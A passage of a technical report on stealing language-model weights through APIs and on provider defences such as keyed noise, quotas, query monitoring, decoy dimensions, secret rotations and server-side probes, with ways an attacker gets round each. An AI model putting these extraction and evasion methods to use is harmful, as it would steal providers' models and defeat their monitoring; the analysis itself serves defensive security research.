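Rounding and noise both seemed to succeed completely as defences at the step that worked best without perturbation. At a step of 0.30, however, the alignment rose to 0.9188 under rounding and 0.9081 under noise, about as high as without a defence. The attacker can choose the step without knowing the true weights, by trying several and keeping the one whose recovered directions best reproduce the measurements. Each step tried takes another 8,193 queries.

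Hasan and Vassilev point out that this does not rule out noise as a defence. The perturbations were tiny, and the steps can't grow indefinitely because a function's curvature changes over longer distances. Noise a hundred times larger would require steps ten times as long, which might no longer measure the curvature at the chosen point. A provider could therefore make this attack much harder with noise that least squares would easily remove.

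### Noise designed to hide the width

In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) designed noise specifically to hide the drop in the singular values. They borrowed the idea from watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let a provider recognise its model's text.

Several simple defences failed. Adding the same vector to every answer leaves the other dimensions unchanged, so the attack still works. Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's answers but did not hide the width. Sorting the noise to match the order of the logits kept the most likely token in first place, but the sorted noise revealed the width even without the logits.

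The method uses a secret key to turn the final hidden state into a seed for the noise. The same prompt always gets the same noise, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. The method doesn't base the seed on the last few tokens, because an attacker could then give thousands of prompts the same noise by adding the same ending to each.

Adding noise directly to the logits lowered the model's scores, so Boyle and colleagues passed the logits through softplus, ln(1 + *e*ᵗ), before adding noise. Softplus hardly changes large positive logits, squeezes negative ones towards zero and preserves their order. An attacker can undo softplus alone, but the added noise makes this harder. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. "Probability moved" is the share of total probability that ends up on different tokens.

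| Defence | MMLU | Probability moved | Agreement on top 50 tokens | Hid the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0% | 100% | No |
| Random noise on half the logits | 53.7% | 23% | 76% | Yes |
| Adding 2 to half the logits | 49.3% | 34% | 66% | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.8% | 48% | 100% | No |
| Softplus, then adding 1 to a quarter | 56.7% | 50% | 92% | No |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 50% | 94% | Yes |

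The last method lowers the MMLU score by about one point, so a customer who only wants text would hardly notice it. But it puts half the probability in the wrong place, so researchers could no longer use the logits to measure how probable a text is or to compare two versions of a model closely.

It is also unclear how well the noise would work against an attacker who sends more queries. Boyle and colleagues used 10,000 prompts for each attack. When they added fresh noise to every answer, an attacker could begin to detect the model's width by repeating the prompts about 40 times and averaging the answers. Keyed noise still hid the width after 50 rounds, the most they tried. But repeating a prompt doesn't help against keyed noise, so they averaged the answers to different prompts, which blurs the logits as well as the noise.

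An attacker would probably do better to keep all 500,000 answers separate. Noise that is independent across prompts spreads over all 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B's vocabulary, while the logits stay within 4,096 dimensions, so the two should become easier to tell apart with more prompts. This argument applies to noise added directly to the logits. Softplus curves the space in which the logits lie, and Boyle and colleagues leave attacks on the combined method to future work.

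The tests also measured only whether the attack found the width, not how much of the output layer it could still recover. The width is one of the easier things to guess, and a careful provider assumes the attacker already knows it.

### How long a quota delays an attacker

A provider can return exact answers but limit how many it gives. A daily quota only delays the attacker, because the weights stay the same from day to day and equations collected earlier remain valid.

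The table shows how long extracting weights from the example model would take if each account could process 10,000 tokens a day, about 7,500 English words. The rows marked as minimums come from the bit count and don't correspond to any known attack.

| What the interface returns | What the attacker gets | Tokens needed | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Whole model (minimum) | 66 billion | 18,000 years | 180 years |
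| Top five logprobs, with logit bias | Output layer, up to *G* | 526 million | 144 years | 1.4 years |
| Full logits | Whole model (minimum) | 8.5 million | 2.3 years | 9 days |
| Full logits | Output layer, up to *G* | 8,192 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Hidden states after every layer | Whole model (minimum) | 108,000 | 11 days | 1 day |
| Inputs and outputs of every matrix | All weights in the 80 layers | 28,672 | 3 days | 1 day |

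The quota works well for text and reasonably well for a few logprobs. For an interface that returns the inputs and outputs of every matrix, it delays the attacker by three days. To delay the attacker by five years, the provider would have to limit all users combined to about 16 tokens a day.

Replacing the model with a newly trained one would make the old equations useless, but a light update would not. In tests by Horwitz and colleagues, instruction tuning changed Mistral-7B's weights by only about 0.00005 each, which an attacker could treat as a little extra noise.

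Carlini and colleagues describe a limit on queries per prompt that could stop the output-layer attack rather than only delay it. Suppose an interface to the example model returns five logprobs per query and allows 1,600 queries with logit bias per prompt. The attacker can then learn at most 8,000 logits for each hidden state. This is fewer than the hidden state's 8,192 unknown entries, so the linear attack fails however long it runs.

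Limiting the number of queries per prompt has several drawbacks. A limit set just below the model's width reveals that width, so the provider has to choose a number that doesn't depend on the model. The provider must also keep a record of every query. An attacker could split the queries for one prompt among many accounts, so the provider would have to compare prompts across all its customers, which is a privacy risk.

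### Detecting suspicious queries

A provider that records queries can also look for signs of an attack. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring among the usual protections of commercial services, but note that comprehensive defences are hard to afford at scale. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade the detectors proposed for earlier kinds of model stealing, and that a reliable detector would have to improve on the best existing ones.

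How easy an attack is to detect depends on the interface. An attacker rebuilding a full logit vector from five logprobs sends about 32,000 queries with the same prompt, raising a different set of tokens each time, which few honest customers would do. The curvature attack is also recognisable because it sends thousands of vectors in a regular pattern around a single point.

The attack on activations looks like ordinary research. An attacker only needs to send 28,672 tokens of mixed text and record the values in every layer, which a researcher studying how a model processes language might well do too. An attacker who can insert vectors can avoid the conspicuous ones with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because random vectors determine a matrix almost as well.

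Detection may also come too late, because a single request could return everything the attacker needs for the 80 layers. A provider would have to judge the request before answering it. Detection is therefore most useful for interfaces that leak slowly, which are also the ones where quotas work best.

### Removing logit bias or logprobs

Narrower answers reduce what anyone can collect, so the provider doesn't have to tell attackers from researchers. Removing logit bias is the most effective change against the output-layer attack. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to recover full outputs from an API that doesn't offer it. But customers would lose its legitimate uses, such as blocking words or imitating the effects of fine-tuning.

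Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping the first of these uses by letting customers list tokens that the model must not produce. They say this block-list would still prevent their attack, but that seems true only if the API doesn't also return logprobs. Blocking a token, much like lowering its logit by 1, raises the top token's logprob, and the size of the rise reveals the blocked token's probability.

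A provider can also allow logit bias or logprobs, but not both in the same request. OpenAI had already used a similar rule in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with the echo option. Echo repeated the prompt in the answer, so the combination gave logprobs for every position in the prompt at once.

Separating logit bias from logprobs raises the cost of the attack about tenfold, according to Carlini and colleagues, but does not stop it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the space of outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with logprobs. Without them, using the simple search that Morris and colleagues had published, they estimated $16,384, which a competitor could easily pay.

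Google and OpenAI chose restrictions of this type in response to the attack. In OpenAI's version, the returned logprobs ignore the bias. This works only if the API also hides the logprob of a token the customer has forced the model to generate. Otherwise a customer could force any token and read its true logprob, at one query per token. Boyle and colleagues wrote in 2026 that major models no longer support the queries the original attack relied on.

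These restrictions hinder auditors more than most customers. An outsider with full logits could check for unannounced changes and perhaps recognise a LoRA update, which would alter the space of possible outputs only slightly. They could also find tokens that the model can never choose because some other token always scores higher. Finlayson and colleagues therefore see no need for providers to change their APIs. That judgement is easier to accept for an output layer than for interfaces that reveal the layers below.

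A provider could instead change the model so that full logits no longer leak the layer. The attack works because the example model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions. Carlini and colleagues consider splitting the output layer into two matrices, with a non-linear function between them and a middle vector longer than the vocabulary. In the example model, the second matrix alone would need at least 128,256 × 128,256 weights, or 16.4 billion, nearly a quarter of the present total. Finlayson and colleagues point to models that use single bytes instead of tokens. These have only about 256 possible outputs, fewer than their hidden dimensions, so the attack would not work, but the provider would have to train a new model.

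### Decoy dimensions

An easier defence is to make an existing model look wider than it is. The provider adds columns to the output layer and fills the matching entries of the hidden state with random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. They kept the added columns small enough not to affect the model's predictions much, but large enough to look real.

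The random numbers have to stay the same when a user repeats a prompt. If they changed, an attacker could subtract one answer from another, cancelling the real part of the hidden state and leaving only the decoys. A few hundred such differences would reveal all 256 decoy dimensions, and the attacker could then remove them.

Even good decoys hide only the width, because the attacker still recovers a space that contains all the real logits, along with some useless dimensions. Decoys would hide even less in an interface that returned hidden states and neuron values. The extra entries have no influence on the neurons, so least squares would give them weights close to zero.

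### A secret rotation of the activations

A provider could also try to disguise hidden states by multiplying each one by a secret rotation matrix before returning it. No published experiment appears to have tested this defence, but a small example shows its weakness.

Take the neuron with the weights 3 and −1, which returned 1 for the inputs (1, 2) and 5 for the inputs (2, 1). Suppose the provider turns every input by 90 degrees before showing it, so that (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1) and (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The attacker now has these equations:

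−2*a* + *b* = 1

−*a* + 2*b* = 5

The solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the true weights rotated by the same 90 degrees. These weights are wrong, but they give the correct outputs on the rotated inputs. For example, (3, 3) becomes (−3, 3), and the attacker's neuron returns 6, as the real neuron does for (3, 3).

The same happens in the whole model if the provider applies the same rotation to the hidden state everywhere, because such a rotation is a symmetry of the transformer. The attacker gets a working copy of the model in different coordinates and doesn't need the original ones.

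Using a different rotation at each point in the model adds only a little work for the attacker. The hidden state after attention is the sum of the hidden state before it and the attention output. Even if the provider rotates all three differently, the state after attention is still one unknown matrix times the state before it plus another unknown matrix times the attention output. The attacker can find both matrices with an ordinary regression with 16,384 inputs, and they show how the rotations are related. Giving each account its own rotation has a similar weakness, because an attacker who sends the same 8,192 tokens from two accounts can work out how to convert one set of readings into the other.

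Using a new rotation for every text would prevent attackers from combining short texts, but a single prompt of 28,672 tokens would still give them enough readings. It would also ruin most research, since no one could check whether a direction in the hidden state means the same thing in two texts.

Rotating the neuron values offers more protection. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons is not a symmetry of the network, and the attacker can't simply work in the rotated coordinates. They would have to unmix the neurons or fit a copy of the whole feed-forward block. But the rotation would also prevent researchers from studying individual neurons.

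### Returning results instead of activations

Many researchers need only values calculated from the activations, not the raw activations. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that detects whether a hidden state contains a particular piece of information, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. The simplest probe multiplies each of the hidden state's 8,192 entries by a weight and adds up the results. If the provider runs the probe on its own server, it can return one score per token instead of the hidden state.

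Based on the bit count, an attacker would need at least 70.6 billion such scores at 16 bits each to cover the example model. This protection disappears if users can run unlimited probes. A user could submit 8,192 probes, each with a weight of 1 for a different entry and 0 for the others, and read the complete hidden state. RAND warned of the same problem with code that reads one weight by its index. A trained probe can also leak information, because its 8,192 weights depend on the hidden states in the training data. The provider should therefore return the scores without the probe.

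Checking every probe for such tricks would be difficult, but a cap on the total amount of data makes it unnecessary. RAND's example of a cap, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, comes to 1.4 gigabytes for the example model. That is enough for about 705 million probe scores, or 100 probes run on 7 million tokens. The inputs and outputs of every matrix come to about 11 million numbers per token, so an attacker collecting them would reach the cap after 64 tokens, even if they were disguised as probe scores.

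The cap has to cover all users together, or an attacker with 100 accounts could collect in a year as much data as the weights contain. It would also rule out work that needs large numbers of raw activations, unless the provider runs that work on its own machines. Researchers who explore a model's activations without a fixed question would lose the most, because they would have to decide what to calculate before seeing any data, while those who already know what they are looking for would lose little.
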